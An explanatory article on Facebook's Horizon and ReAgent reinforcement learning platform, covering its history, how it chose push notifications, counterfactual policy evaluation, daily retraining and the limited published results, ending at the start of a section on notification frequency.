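# Horizon and ReAgent: Facebook's reinforcement learning platform for notifications and recommendations

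## Where Horizon came from and what became of it

Horizon is an open-source platform for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do from the rewards that follow its actions. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, announced Horizon in November 2018 and made it part of a larger toolkit, ReAgent, in October 2019. Facebook's engineers used Horizon to tune video streaming, to filter suggestions in the Messenger app and, in the use they documented best, to decide which push notifications to send to people's phones.

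### Predicting a tap and deciding to interrupt

One such notification is for the owner of a Facebook group who has to approve or reject thirteen requests to join. Facebook's servers can send it to the owner's phone or drop it.

Supervised learning turns this into a prediction problem. Engineers gather many past notifications, label each one according to whether the recipient tapped it, and train a model to predict the label for new ones. The model outputs a probability, and someone still has to write the rule that converts it into an action. The simplest rule is to send the notification only if the probability is above a cutoff. Jason Gauci, the engineer who led Horizon, said that a Facebook team that notified the owners of pages and groups worked this way. He described it in CoRecursive's *Reinforcement Learning At Facebook*, a podcast interview that MyPodcastData dates to 1 February 2021.

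A tap is a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for an outcome that is harder to measure. Gauci said the team wanted to provide value to the owner, but a notification can easily get a tap without providing much value. An owner who would have dealt with the requests at four o'clock anyway gains almost nothing from an alert at three, even if they are likely to tap it. The decision to send should depend on incremental value, which is how much more value the owner gets if the alert is sent than if it isn't.

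An invented example shows how far the two approaches can diverge. One owner visits the group every afternoon and taps 60 percent of alerts. This owner clears the requests on the same day 97 percent of the time with an alert and 95 percent without one. A second owner rarely visits and taps only 25 percent of alerts, but clears the requests on the same day 30 percent of the time with an alert and 5 percent without one. A model that predicts taps ranks the first owner higher, while a comparison of outcomes favours the second, because the alert adds 25 percentage points instead of 2. Nobody can observe the same owner at the same moment both with and without an alert, so the logs record only one of the two outcomes for each decision, and the system has to estimate the other from similar cases.

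Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from the decision itself. The *state* is what the system has on record when it must choose: how many days have passed since the owner last visited, how often the owner approves requests, what the notification is about. The *actions* are send and drop. The *reward* is a number that the system computes afterwards from what the person did. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action, and training aims at a policy that accumulates as much reward as possible over time. Many RL methods get there by estimating a *Q-value* for each action, the total future reward to expect from taking that action in that state:

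Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r₀ the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. E denotes expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Subtracting a model's estimate of Q(drop) from its estimate of Q(send) for the group owner gives the alert's estimated incremental value, including its later effects.

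The reward still consists of things Facebook can log. *Horizon*, the platform's technical paper (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2019), describes a notification model that was rewarded for interactions and activity on Facebook and penalized for each notification it sent. This reward is also a proxy, though it is broader than a tap and covers a longer period.

### A failed attempt at the feed

Gauci came to this view of recommendations through games. As a graduate student he evolved neural networks to play capture the flag, keeping the random changes that won more matches. Later, at Google, he was on the team that built YouTube's recommendation algorithm, and he came to think that the industry was applying supervised learning to a decision problem. His main example was exploration. A recommender that always shows the item with the highest predicted score collects no data on whether a person would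 have liked something else. To get that data, it has to show a low-scoring item now and then and record the response. RL treats such experiments as part of the task, which sorting items by predicted engagement does not.

Gauci joined Facebook in about 2016 to rethink how the company ranked posts in the News Feed. He told CoRecursive the hope was that RL would deal with clickbait and with the cold-start problem, the difficulty of personalising for a person or an item with little history. He and a few contractors who knew RL well could not get it to work, and Facebook let their contracts lapse. Gauci carried on alone. He received poor performance ratings, felt increasingly guilty about spending the company's money, and talked with his wife about giving up.

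Gauci then asked for permission to publish the code so that he could keep working on it if Facebook fired him. By his account, his director approved the request about as casually as a manager approves a meal expense.

The team that notified page and group owners was the first to adopt the software. Gauci described it as far out on the fringe of the company. He thought a fringe team went first because the most important teams are nearly always under pressure and have little freedom to try something unproven, so people with contrarian ideas end up on less central teams. The trial went well enough that other teams adopted the software too, and Gauci moved into management.

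That explanation is organisational, and Gauci gave no technical reason for the failure on the feed. A plausible one is that the notification problem has only two actions, while a feed has to choose among a great many posts and put them in order. Gauci and colleagues wrote that many domains at Facebook involve more than a million possible actions, often short-lived ones, and that a standard Q-value network is impractical there. It is unclear from the interview how much of the trouble came from the method and how much from the choice of team. The original goal took years. The host remarked in 2021, some five years after Gauci arrived, that the News Feed team was only then starting to use the platform.

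### The announcement of 2018

Facebook presented Horizon in November 2018 as the first open-source RL platform for production, a way to bring a promising research field into products that billions of people use. It said that most machine-learning systems generate predictions that engineers must then turn into a policy, whereas an RL system makes the decisions and adapts to the feedback. The company listed three internal uses over the previous year: notifications, the quality of 360-degree video, and suggestions from M, an assistant inside Messenger. The announcement doesn't mention the attempt at feed ranking or the page owners, and its notification example is about posts from friends and family.

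The two accounts are consistent. VentureBeat interviewed Gauci at the time of the announcement and reported that work had begun two and a half years earlier, in the spring of 2016. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the creation of the project's GitHub repository to 27 July 2017. If Facebook's "past year" is roughly accurate, internal use began towards the end of 2017. So the repository existed about fifteen months before the public launch and probably before any product depended on the code, which is the order Gauci remembered. A repository can start out private, so the creation date does not prove that outsiders could read the code in 2017. Nobody else has told the meal-expense approval story on record, but the technical paper confirms that Facebook used Horizon for page administrators' notifications and that supervised models had previously done that job.

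### From Horizon to ReAgent

Eleven months later, Facebook expanded the project and renamed it ReAgent. *Open-sourcing ReAgent, a modular, end-to-end platform for building reasoning systems* explains that, after a year of use, the team had found Horizon's core library better suited to models in development than to models already in service. Horizon was also designed for systems with enough data to start learning by trial and error, which new products lack. The new name, a blend of "reasoning" and "agents", was meant to signal a scope beyond RL.

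ReAgent had three parts, which engineers could use separately or together:

- a collection of models that make decisions and learn from the feedback;
- an offline evaluator, which estimates how a changed model would perform before it reaches users;
- a serving platform, which scores and ranks the possible actions when a person does something in the app, then collects the response as material for further training.

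The most substantial addition to the models was a family of simpler methods called bandits, after the slot machine. A multi-armed bandit chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of options and keeps track of how well each one pays. It makes no attempt to model how today's choice alters tomorrow's situation, and for that reason it can get by on far less data than full RL. UCB1, one of the bandit algorithms in ReAgent, picks the option with the highest value of

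average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of choices made in total and n the number of times the system has tried this option. A rarely tried option gets a large bonus, so the system keeps testing it until the evidence against it is good. A contextual bandit does the same kind of thing but also takes account of features of the person and the moment.

Facebook described how a team with a new product could progress through these methods. The team starts with handwritten rules because it has no feedback to learn from yet. Once it has some, it can use a multi-armed bandit to improve the choices for all users at once. To personalize choices, it collects feedback along with its context and moves to a contextual bandit or RL. Without a shared toolkit, each stage might have required a separate project.

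Serving posed a different problem because Facebook's products ran on systems in several programming languages, including C++, PHP and Python, with different services for logging data. Supporting each one could have taken years, so the team wrote a small C++ library that an engineer can embed in any application and connect to its existing logging.

By then, the company reported, ReAgent was driving tens of billions of decisions a day. Its examples were the timing and relevance of notifications on Facebook and Instagram, and sticker suggestions in the News Feed, where models showed people a wider range of stickers while the rate of "meaningful interactions" held steady. The post neither gives figures for the stickers nor defines a meaningful interaction. Suggesting stickers is a much smaller task than ranking the feed, which may be why the News Feed team was still described as a newcomer in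 the 2021 interview. The notes to another interview with Gauci, episode 448 of TWIML (2021), list ranking, recommendations and the company's marketplace among ReAgent's uses.

### Archiving and replacement by Pearl

Meta has since abandoned ReAgent as a public project. A notice at the top of the repository's README describes it as "officially archived and no longer maintained" and directs readers to Pearl, a newer library from Meta's Applied Reinforcement Learning team. The notice is undated, but it was written between December 2023, when Meta released Pearl, and early 2025, by which time the software index Ecosyste.ms had a copy of it. In that index's data, GitHub's own "archived" setting was still off, and the last change to the repository dated from 26 November 2024. By then, 172 people had contributed to the code. Facebook's page on the Python Package Index still offers ReAgent's only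 packaged release, version 0.1, and has no archive notice.

The website for Pearl, Meta's new library, labels ReAgent "Superseded by Pearl" and compares the two in a table of features. The table lists ReAgent as supporting offline learning, contextual bandits and changing sets of actions. It marks other features as missing, including intelligent exploration, safe decision making and history summarisation.

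Intelligent exploration means choosing what to try next according to how uncertain its value is, instead of at random. The table gives ReAgent no tick for this, although ReAgent's README lists UCB1 and Thompson sampling, two standard methods of this kind, among its bandit algorithms. In *Pearl*, the team's slides presenting the library, Zhu, Bhandari and colleagues name the same two families of method as part of Pearl's exploration module. The slides also list exploration methods for full sequential problems, and the missing tick may refer to those.

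The safety module has two components. The first makes the learner risk-averse. It estimates the distribution of possible returns for each action and ranks actions by the mean minus a multiple of the variance, so widely varying returns lower an action's score. The second gives each action a cost as well as a reward, and maximises total reward while keeping total cost under a limit. Horizon's notification model had one explicit cost, the interruption, which it subtracted from the reward as a penalty, so enough expected activity could always justify another alert. A separate limit on total cost prevents this.

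A system rarely observes everything relevant about a person when it makes a decision. To address this, Pearl can summarise a sequence of recent observations and use the summary as the state, a technique called history summarisation.

The three applications on Pearl's website are recommender systems, auction bidding and creative selection. In auction bidding, the software sets how much of an advertiser's budget to spend each minute; in creative selection, it looks for the version of an advertisement that draws the most response. Meta described Pearl's support for these applications as in progress. Zhu and colleagues charted the difficulties each application raises, and marked dangerous or risky actions as a concern for auction bidding but not for recommender systems. According to their slides, the team also runs a central RL platform behind "dozens of applications across Meta". Neither the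 slides nor the website mentions notifications, so it is unclear from them whether a descendant of the Horizon model still selects which alerts go out.

Pearl shows limited signs of continued activity. Its undated website describes the software as a beta, version 0.1, with more tutorials to come "in 2024". MeshKore's *Pearl* (2026), an entry in a third-party software directory, dates the repository's latest activity to 18 May 2026 but doesn't specify whether that was new development or routine maintenance.

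## How the platform turned logged decisions into a model

Horizon learned from records of decisions that another system had already made. Many RL programs start by acting at random and update themselves as results come in. This is harmless in a game, but Facebook ruled it out for its users in 2018, so a product's first model trained on the decisions of a policy that an engineer had designed. The policy that made the recorded decisions is called the *logged policy*.

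### From log entry to training row

Suppose the logged policy sends the group owner the alert about thirteen join requests. The product's servers record the decision in a row like this one, with invented entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| MDP ID | group owner 5121 |
| Sequence number | Tuesday, 15:00 |
| State features | 6 days since last visit; approves 40 percent of requests; 13 requests waiting |
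| Action | send |
| Possible actions | send, drop |
| Action probability | 0.8 |
| Reward | blank until the owner's response arrives |

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a sequential problem by its states, actions, transitions and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state features have to include any history that matters. In the notification model, one MDP was the series of candidate notifications for one person. The action probability, or *propensity*, is the probability with which the policy chose the logged action. The reward may take hours or days to arrive, so teams usually gave each row a unique key and used it to attach the reward later.

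Horizon's Timeline job joined each row to the next one in the same MDP, because a single row records no consequences beyond its own reward. The job ran on Apache Spark, which divides data processing among many machines. If the owner's next candidate notification comes up on Wednesday morning, Tuesday's row gains Wednesday's state features, the action taken then, the actions that were possible and the time elapsed. The job also added the later rewards in the series and their discounted sum, for use in offline evaluation.

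### Choosing the reward weights

Many developers struggle to express a policy's success as one number, Gauci and colleagues wrote, and watch a suite of metrics instead. Horizon let them log a map of named metrics and their values. Training then computed the reward as the dot product of those metrics, m, and a set of weights, w, that the engineers chose:

r = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + …

Take three metrics: taps, requests handled and alerts sent. In outcome A, the owner gets an alert, taps it and leaves without doing anything, so the metrics are (1, 0, 1). In outcome B, the owner gets no alert and handles three requests that evening, which gives (0, 3, 0). Two sets of weights rank these outcomes in opposite orders:

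- With weights (5, 1, −1), A scores 5 + 0 − 1 = 4 and B scores 3.
- With weights (1, 2, −1), A scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and B scores 6.

The logs don't determine which set of weights is right. The metrics in the rows are the same for both sets, so an engineer can switch from one to the other without regenerating the data, although the model has to train again on the new rewards.

### Preparing the features and testing for a sequence

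State features vary widely in scale. The number of days since the last visit can run into the hundreds, while an approval rate lies between 0 and 1. Neural networks train better when their inputs have similar scales, and mismatched scales are a worse problem in RL because the network's own predictions feed into its later training targets.

Horizon examined each feature and chose a transformation for it. It recognised yes-or-no values, categories and roughly bell-shaped quantities. For a skewed quantity, it checked whether a Box-Cox transformation, which can shorten a long tail, would make it bell-shaped. If not, it used quantiles, which depend on a value's rank within the data. For a bell-shaped feature, the usual step is to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, so 6 days becomes −0.5 if the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 8. The network applied these transformations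 as it read each batch, so engineers could change them without rebuilding the dataset. The exported model used the same transformations in service.

The platform also had a data understanding tool to test whether a problem was suitable for RL. The README in Ecosyste.ms's index calls it the Domain Analysis Tool and says it analyses the importance of state and action features. A problem is sequential only if an action changes some feature of the next state and that feature affects later rewards. For instance, an alert might bring the owner back today, and owners who visited recently might handle more requests tomorrow. If alerts don't affect later rewards, a contextual bandit is enough.

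### Training the Q-network

The notification models used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q-values. For each joined row, Q-learning computes a target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ that were possible there. Training moves the network's estimate of Q(s, a) towards y. If Tuesday's alert brings no response and a one-point penalty, then r = −1. Suppose the network's estimates for Wednesday are 4 for sending and 5 for dropping. With γ = 0.9, the target for Tuesday's "send" is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. If the current estimate is 2, training raises it. The estimates used in the target come from a copy of the network that stays frozen for many updates, so the target doesn't shift at every step.

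Horizon needs the list of possible actions to compute this maximum. Without the list, it could use SARSA, a related method that uses the value of the next action in the log. If that action was "send", the target is −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. SARSA estimates the value of continuing with the logged policy, whereas Q-learning assumes the best available choice from then on.

With the discount factor γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29. Each step in the notification model was a candidate notification, so the same γ can discount a day's delay by different amounts for different people. A reward one day away counts for 90 percent of its value for someone with one candidate a day, but only about 4 percent for someone with thirty, because it is thirty steps away. Engineers could optionally use the elapsed time in the joined row to account for uneven gaps between steps.

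A discrete-action DQN takes the state and produces one Q-value for each action in a fixed list, which suits a choice between send and drop. For large, changing sets of posts, Horizon had a parametric DQN, which takes a state and the features of one action and produces one Q-value for the pair. To choose among 200 posts, the system scores 200 pairs. The model can score a post that did not exist during training if its features resemble those of posts that did. For continuous actions, such as setting numerical parameters, Horizon offered the DDPG algorithm.

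Scoring posts one by one doesn't solve the problem of choosing a whole list. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten posts from a thousand, and each post can draw attention away from the others. ReAgent later added two algorithms for this problem, SlateQ and Seq2Slate. Ie, Jain and colleagues at Google and YouTube introduced SlateQ in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019). It estimates each item's long-term value and weights it by the probability that the user picks that item from the list. That probability comes from a model of how people choose, which includes the possibility that they choose nothing. Seq2Slate builds the list one item at a time, so each choice can take account of the items already in the list.

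### Estimating a new policy from old decisions

Before any user sees a trained model's decisions, counterfactual policy evaluation (CPE) uses the log to estimate how the model would perform. This is difficult because the log records outcomes only for the actions the old policy chose.

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, compared three estimators for single decisions. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the new policy takes the logged action, p for the propensity in the log and R̂(s, a) for a model's prediction of the reward. Let M(s) be the predicted reward averaged over the new policy's own choices in state s. Then, averaging over all rows:

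- direct estimate = average of M(s)
- importance-sampling estimate = average of [π(a|s) / p] × r
- doubly robust estimate = average of M(s) + [π(a|s) / p] × [r − R̂(s, a)]

The direct method's estimates are only as accurate as its reward model. Importance sampling needs no reward model, because it gives more weight to actions the new policy would take more often than the old one did. The doubly robust estimator starts from the reward model's prediction and uses the logged rewards to correct it.

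Imagine ten decisions about similar owners. The logged policy sent alerts with probability 0.8, and the log holds eight sends with a reward of 1 each and two drops with a reward of 3 each, an average of 1.4. The new policy would send half the time. Each send then gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each drop 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, so importance sampling gives

(8 × 0.625 × 1 + 2 × 2.5 × 3) / 10 = 2.0

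Now suppose the reward model correctly predicts 1 for a send but predicts 2 instead of 3 for a drop. The direct estimate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. The doubly robust estimator adds a correction of 2 × 2.5 × (3 − 2) / 10 = 0.5, which also gives 2.0.

Two of the ten rows account for three quarters of the importance-sampling estimate. If one of those drops had a reward of 5 instead of 3, the estimate would have been 2.5. This sensitivity to a few rows is the method's main weakness, and it gets worse as propensities shrink. The doubly robust estimator is usually steadier because it applies the large weights only to the model's errors. It is also unbiased if either the reward model or the propensities are correct. Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine public classification datasets, hiding all but one outcome per example. The direct method had by far the largest bias, and the doubly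 robust estimates varied less than those from importance sampling.

Reweighting the logged decisions doesn't work if the logged policy never took an action that the new one favours. For example, if it always sent the notification in a given state, there are no dropped notifications to reweight there. In the *Usage* guide, ReAgent's developers "strongly encourage" engineers to log a policy with some randomness.

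#### Sequences of decisions

A notification policy makes a series of decisions, and importance sampling over a series multiplies the ratios for all its steps. Ten steps with a ratio of 2 give a weight of 1,024, while ten with a ratio of one half give less than 0.001. A handful of series can then dominate the estimate. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the doubly robust method to such cases by working backwards from the last step:

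Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

V̂ and Q̂ are a model's estimates of the state's value and the action's value, and ρₜ is the ratio π/p for step t. Good estimates usually keep the bracketed term small, so the ratios have less to magnify, but random outcomes can make it large even if the model is perfect.

*Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) introduced MAGIC, an evaluation method that adjusts how much it relies on the model. It applies importance weights to the first few steps of a series and uses the model's prediction for the rest. It repeats this with different switching points, then averages the results, using weights that minimise the estimated squared error. In small simulated problems, MAGIC usually matched or beat the better of the two approaches it combines.

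Horizon ran both sequential estimators automatically alongside the three single-step ones. The sequential estimators needed the rows in their original order, but stable training needs them shuffled, so Horizon collected samples during training and sorted them back into sequence after each pass through the data. Jiang and Li require evaluation data that was not used to produce the policy, but Gauci and colleagues describe evaluating on samples from training. A policy can look better on the rows it learned from than on new ones. ReAgent's guide allows for a separate evaluation dataset.

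#### The offline figures

In the 2019 version of their paper, Gauci and colleagues plotted estimates of an RL model's cumulative reward, which ranged from 1.5 to 1.8 times the logged policy's. A similar plot in Facebook's 2018 post shows an estimate of about 2 times, but its caption doesn't name the product or define the reward.

The estimators made these predictions from old logs, before any users had received the new policy's decisions. Errors in the propensities or the value model could shift the result. Selection could shift it too, because Gauci and colleagues proposed automated searches that pick the model settings with the highest CPE score, and in a large search the highest score is probably due partly to luck. The ratio also depends on where the reward scale starts. If the old policy earns 1 point per decision and the new one earns 2, the ratio is 2. Adding 2 points to every decision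 cuts the ratio to 1.33, although the improvement is still 1 point. If the estimate was acceptable, Facebook could then test the policy in a small live experiment to measure its actual effect.

CPE estimates reward, so even a perfect estimate can't show whether the engineers chose good weights. Under the first set of weights above, a policy that collects empty taps earns a high reward, and an accurate CPE estimate would also be high. Measuring the same reward live has the same limitation.

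### Serving the model and logging its decisions

Once a model had passed evaluation, Horizon exported it in ONNX, a portable file format, and deployed it to thousands of machines. A product team could take the raw Q-values and write its own policy, or use one of two that came with the model. The deterministic policy always takes the action with the highest score. The softmax policy turns the scores into probabilities:

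p(a) = exp(Q(a) / T) / Σ exp(Q(b) / T)

The sum is over all possible actions b, and the temperature T controls how random the choice is. If "send" scores 3.5 and "drop" 3.0, a temperature of 1 gives "send" a probability of 62 percent, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to over 99 percent. The servers logged these probabilities with the chosen action, and the next round of CPE used them as propensities. Facebook said that most teams deployed a new model every day.

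### Extrapolation error and the daily loop

The maximum in the Q-learning target is especially risky for models that learn from a fixed log. It covers every possible action in the next state, including ones the logged policy rarely took there. The network has little data for estimating the values of those actions, and the maximum tends to select estimates that are too high. These inflated values then enter the targets for earlier states. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls this *extrapolation error*. A system that can try an overrated action gets less reward than predicted and corrects the estimate, but a fixed log doesn't allow this. In one of the paper's experiments with a simulated hopping robot, two learners used the same algorithm and data, but only one controlled the robot. The other did far worse in every trial.

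That result involved continuous movements, but a later test was closer to Facebook's situation. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) trained models on nine Atari games using ten million steps from a single, partly trained policy. They chose one fixed policy to resemble real-world systems and cited Horizon, whose paper Conti also co-wrote, as the example. Standard DQN generally performed worse than the policy that had produced the data.

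Their remedy was a version of BCQ that considers an action only if its estimated probability under the logged policy, divided by that of the most likely action, exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and a threshold of 1 gives pure imitation. For the owner above, "drop" has a relative probability of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so the study's threshold of 0.3 would rule it out. Because it stayed close to the log, BCQ avoided the worst errors and beat every other method in all nine games, but it had little room to improve and in most games only matched the original policy with its random moves removed.

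A choice between send and drop should be less exposed to this problem than an Atari game, because a little randomness puts both actions in the log. Continued data collection also protected Horizon. Gauci and colleagues retrained the notification model every day on tens of millions of steps from people whose notifications it was choosing, with some exploration. If the model overrated sending alerts to inactive owners, it sent more of them, and the next day's log recorded how those owners responded. The team observed that this helped online usage metrics but gave no figures.

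A bad model could still do damage for a day before the next one replaced it. Gauci told CoRecursive that training therefore began by copying whatever policy had produced the data, even if that was the previous day's model. ReAgent's README lists this technique as behaviour cloning. RL began to change the copy only once the team was confident that it would make the same decisions as the original. The software measured how far the new policy had moved from the old one, and training stopped when the team could no longer say, with a chosen level of confidence, that the new policy wasn't worse.

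Gauci mentioned 99 and 99.9 percent as possible levels. Taken literally, with daily releases, 99 percent would allow three or four worse models a year, and 99.9 percent would allow about one every three years. The stricter level also means smaller changes each day. Gauci said that because each turn of the loop took a full day, models launched a year earlier were still improving.

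## How the notification policy worked and what Facebook reported

### The old filter

A comment on someone's photo, a post in a group they have joined or an update to an event can all trigger a notification. Before Horizon, Facebook used supervised models to choose which of these candidates to push to the person's phone. Gauci and colleagues describe two predictions behind the choice: the chance that the person would tap the notification, and the chance that it would lead to "meaningful interactions", a term they don't define. The filter added the predictions together, each with its own weight:

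score = weight₁ × P(event₁) + weight₂ × P(event₂) + …

Suppose a tap has a weight of 1 and a meaningful interaction a weight of 2. Someone who opens Facebook several times a day has a 50 percent chance of tapping the alert and a 10 percent chance of interacting, for a score of 0.70. Someone who visits every couple of weeks has a 20 percent chance of tapping and an 8 percent chance of interacting, for a score of 0.36. With a cutoff of 0.5, only the frequent visitor gets the alert.

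Gauci and colleagues objected that this score missed the long-term and incremental value of sending a notification. Some effects appear long after the decision, and others are hard to trace to the notification, as when a person reads an alert on the lock screen, ignores it and opens the app that evening. Adding more events to the sum would not have fixed this, because each term predicts only what follows a sent notification, not what would happen without it. In its 2018 announcement, Facebook pointed out that someone who visits several times a day may not need an alert about a post they would have seen anyway, while a less active person might miss news from family and friends. In an earlier version of the technical paper, Gauci and colleagues also criticised the fixed cutoff, since some people mind notifications more than others.

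### Reward and penalty

The replacement was a DQN that decided whether to send or drop each of a person's candidate notifications, using features of the person and the candidate. Interactions and activity on Facebook increased its reward, and each notification sent reduced it.

Activity can earn a reward even if no notification came before it. If the system drops a candidate notification at nine and the person opens the app at noon anyway, the reward from that visit counts towards the value of dropping it. The model can therefore learn that some people don't need a notification to open the app.

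Public descriptions of the reward differ. Facebook said in its announcement that the model received a reward when someone engaged with a post they would otherwise have missed. In the Fortune article *You Can Now Use Facebook's AI Brains to Build the Next Addictive App*, Vanian (2018) reported that staff rewarded the system when alerts led people to interact with other users and penalized it when alerts got no response.

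A log can't directly show whether someone would otherwise have missed a post, so Facebook's wording probably describes the comparison between the two Q-values, not the reward. The penalty in Vanian's account would produce a different policy. A penalty only on ignored alerts would give the system little incentive to withhold an alert that a person would tap but didn't need, whereas a penalty on every send provides that incentive. The technical paper is the most detailed of the three accounts and the most likely to be exact, but it doesn't give the reward weights or the size of the penalty.

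### The decision rule

At each candidate, the system subtracted one Q-value from the other and passed the result through a sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1:

send if sigmoid(Q(send) − Q(drop)) ≥ threshold; otherwise drop

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Equal Q-values give a score of 0.5. The two visitors from the earlier example might have these values, with a penalty of 0.10 per send:

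| | Frequent visitor | Occasional visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a tap | 50 percent | 20 percent |
| Q(drop) | 5.10 | 2.40 |
| Extra future reward from sending, before the penalty | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Q(send) | 5.05 | 2.60 |
| Q(send) − Q(drop) | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| Sigmoid score | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Decision at a threshold of 0.52 | drop | send |

The frequent visitor has a higher Q-value for sending (5.05) than the occasional visitor (2.60) because the frequent visitor will be active on Facebook with or without the alert. The alert adds so little that the penalty outweighs it. The occasional visitor is less likely to tap the alert, but it has more effect on what that person does afterwards.

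A score of 0.55 is the probability of "send" under the softmax policy at a temperature of 1. The system compares this score with a cutoff instead of making a random draw, so 0.55 doesn't mean that anything has a 55 percent chance of happening. The score also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward and penalty would double the occasional visitor's difference to 0.40 and raise the score to 0.60, even though nothing about the person had changed.

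The difference between Q(send) and Q(drop) can be small compared with the Q-values. If the network overestimated the frequent visitor's Q(send) by 3 percent and got Q(drop) right, the difference would rise to about 0.10 and the system would send the alert. Errors that affect both estimates equally cancel out. A fixed cutoff is deterministic, so any randomness in the log had to come from exploration added while the system was running. Gauci and colleagues don't report how much exploration there was.

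### The threshold controller

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard device for holding a measured quantity near a target, automatically adjusted the threshold to keep the mix of sends and drops close to the previous policy's. Suppose the old filter sent 10 percent of candidates and the new model sends 13 percent. The controller raises the threshold based on the current gap of 3 percentage points, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. If sends fall below 10 percent, it lowers the threshold.

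*Reinforcement Learning-based Product Delivery Frequency Control* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explains why Facebook needed a controller for a later notification system trained with ReAgent. In preliminary tests, total notification volume fluctuated by 10 to 20 percent, enough to set off alerts in the company's monitoring systems. Daily retraining couldn't keep up with traffic changes caused by weekends, holidays and alterations to other services, because the training data covered several weeks. Adjusting the penalty didn't reliably fix the problem either.

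Such a controller partly overrides the balance between reward and penalty. At a threshold of 0.5, the system sends an alert whenever the model estimates that sending is at least as good as dropping. At 0.52, the estimated value of sending must exceed that of dropping by at least ln(0.52 / 0.48), or 0.08. A third person with a difference of 0.05 would score 0.51 and get nothing, even though the model estimates that the alert's benefit outweighs its penalty. The higher threshold in effect adds 0.08 to the penalty for sending. A threshold below 0.5 lets through alerts that the model estimates will do slightly more harm than good, as measured by the reward.

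Changing the penalty may then have little effect on volume. Suppose engineers cut it from 0.10 to 0.04. If today's alert doesn't affect later sends, every difference rises by 0.06. More candidates pass, volume exceeds the target, and the controller raises the required difference from 0.08 to 0.14, so the same alerts go out as before. The cancellation is less exact when an alert affects how many later alerts a person gets, since each of those has its own penalty. But the total still depends largely on how many notifications the old filter sent.

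Facebook's announcement described a simpler rule, under which a notification went out only if its value exceeded the penalty. The two rules are equivalent only at a threshold of 0.5. The earlier version of the technical paper compares the two Q-values without mentioning a sigmoid or a controller, so the team may have added them after the launch.

### The push-notification test

Gauci and colleagues report an A/B test in which the RL model chose notifications for one group of people and a non-RL model chose them for a control group. Their daily plot of the metric that the model was optimising shows the two groups starting level and the RL group then moving ahead. They also report a "significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions" from replacing the supervised system with RL for certain types of notification.

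This is stronger evidence than the offline estimates, but neither the plot's caption nor the text gives the size of the improvement. The paper omits the metric, the notification types, the number of people in the test and a margin of error. "Significant" may mean statistically significant or just large.

Gauci and colleagues attribute the growing lead to daily retraining on data the model had generated itself. That is plausible, but the lead could also have grown in a similar way without retraining if people's habits took time to change and the policy gradually brought inactive people back. A third group that kept the first day's model could have distinguished between these explanations, but the paper doesn't describe one.

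In the announcement, Facebook said that notifications had become more relevant "without increasing the total number" sent. It gave no figures for relevance or volume, and said only that relevance meant more than taps. If the controller was already running, steady volume was a condition of the deployment and is little evidence of what the model had learned. The total could also have stayed constant while many notifications shifted from frequent visitors to occasional ones, so some people may have started to get many more alerts.

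Teams gradually extended a new model to more people after the first small experiment, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Gives Away AI Tools Used to Improve Video, Messenger* (2018). Gauci told Vanian that Facebook tested its AI continuously and that its policy and notifications teams were watching the system. Neither account includes results from those later stages.

### Page administrators

The model for page administrators also chose whether to send or drop each notification, using hundreds of features. According to Gauci and colleagues, the earlier supervised models had increased administrators' activity but always lowered notification quality, for example by reducing the click-through rate. Facebook trained the RL model on several weeks of data so that it could identify administrators whom notifications would help keep active over the long term. The paper reports that "daily, weekly,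 and monthly metrics" improved after deployment without a loss of quality. It doesn't name those metrics, give their values, or mention a control group.

In an interview with CoRecursive some years later, Gauci said the aim was to send page owners fewer notifications while preserving a measure of value based on how they used the site. The measure included whether a page was growing and whether its owner dealt with requests to join a group, among other things. He recalled that notifications fell by "something like 20 or 30%" and value rose slightly, but he didn't say how long the comparison lasted, how many people it covered or how much value rose. The technical paper doesn't report a change in notification volume for this product.

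A fall of 20 to 30 percent is compatible with the steady volume that Facebook reported for push notifications more generally, because the two claims concern different products. The page team wanted to send fewer notifications, while the controller on the general push model kept its send rate near the old one.

### Choosing how many notifications to schedule

The most detailed results come from the later system that Liu and colleagues built with ReAgent. It managed promotional notifications, such as reminders of missed posts and suggestions of new friends, sent by email, mobile push and other channels. Once a day it chose one of six notification frequencies for each person, and other software supplied the content. The reward was a weighted sum of two daily metrics minus a penalty proportional to the number of notifications scheduled.

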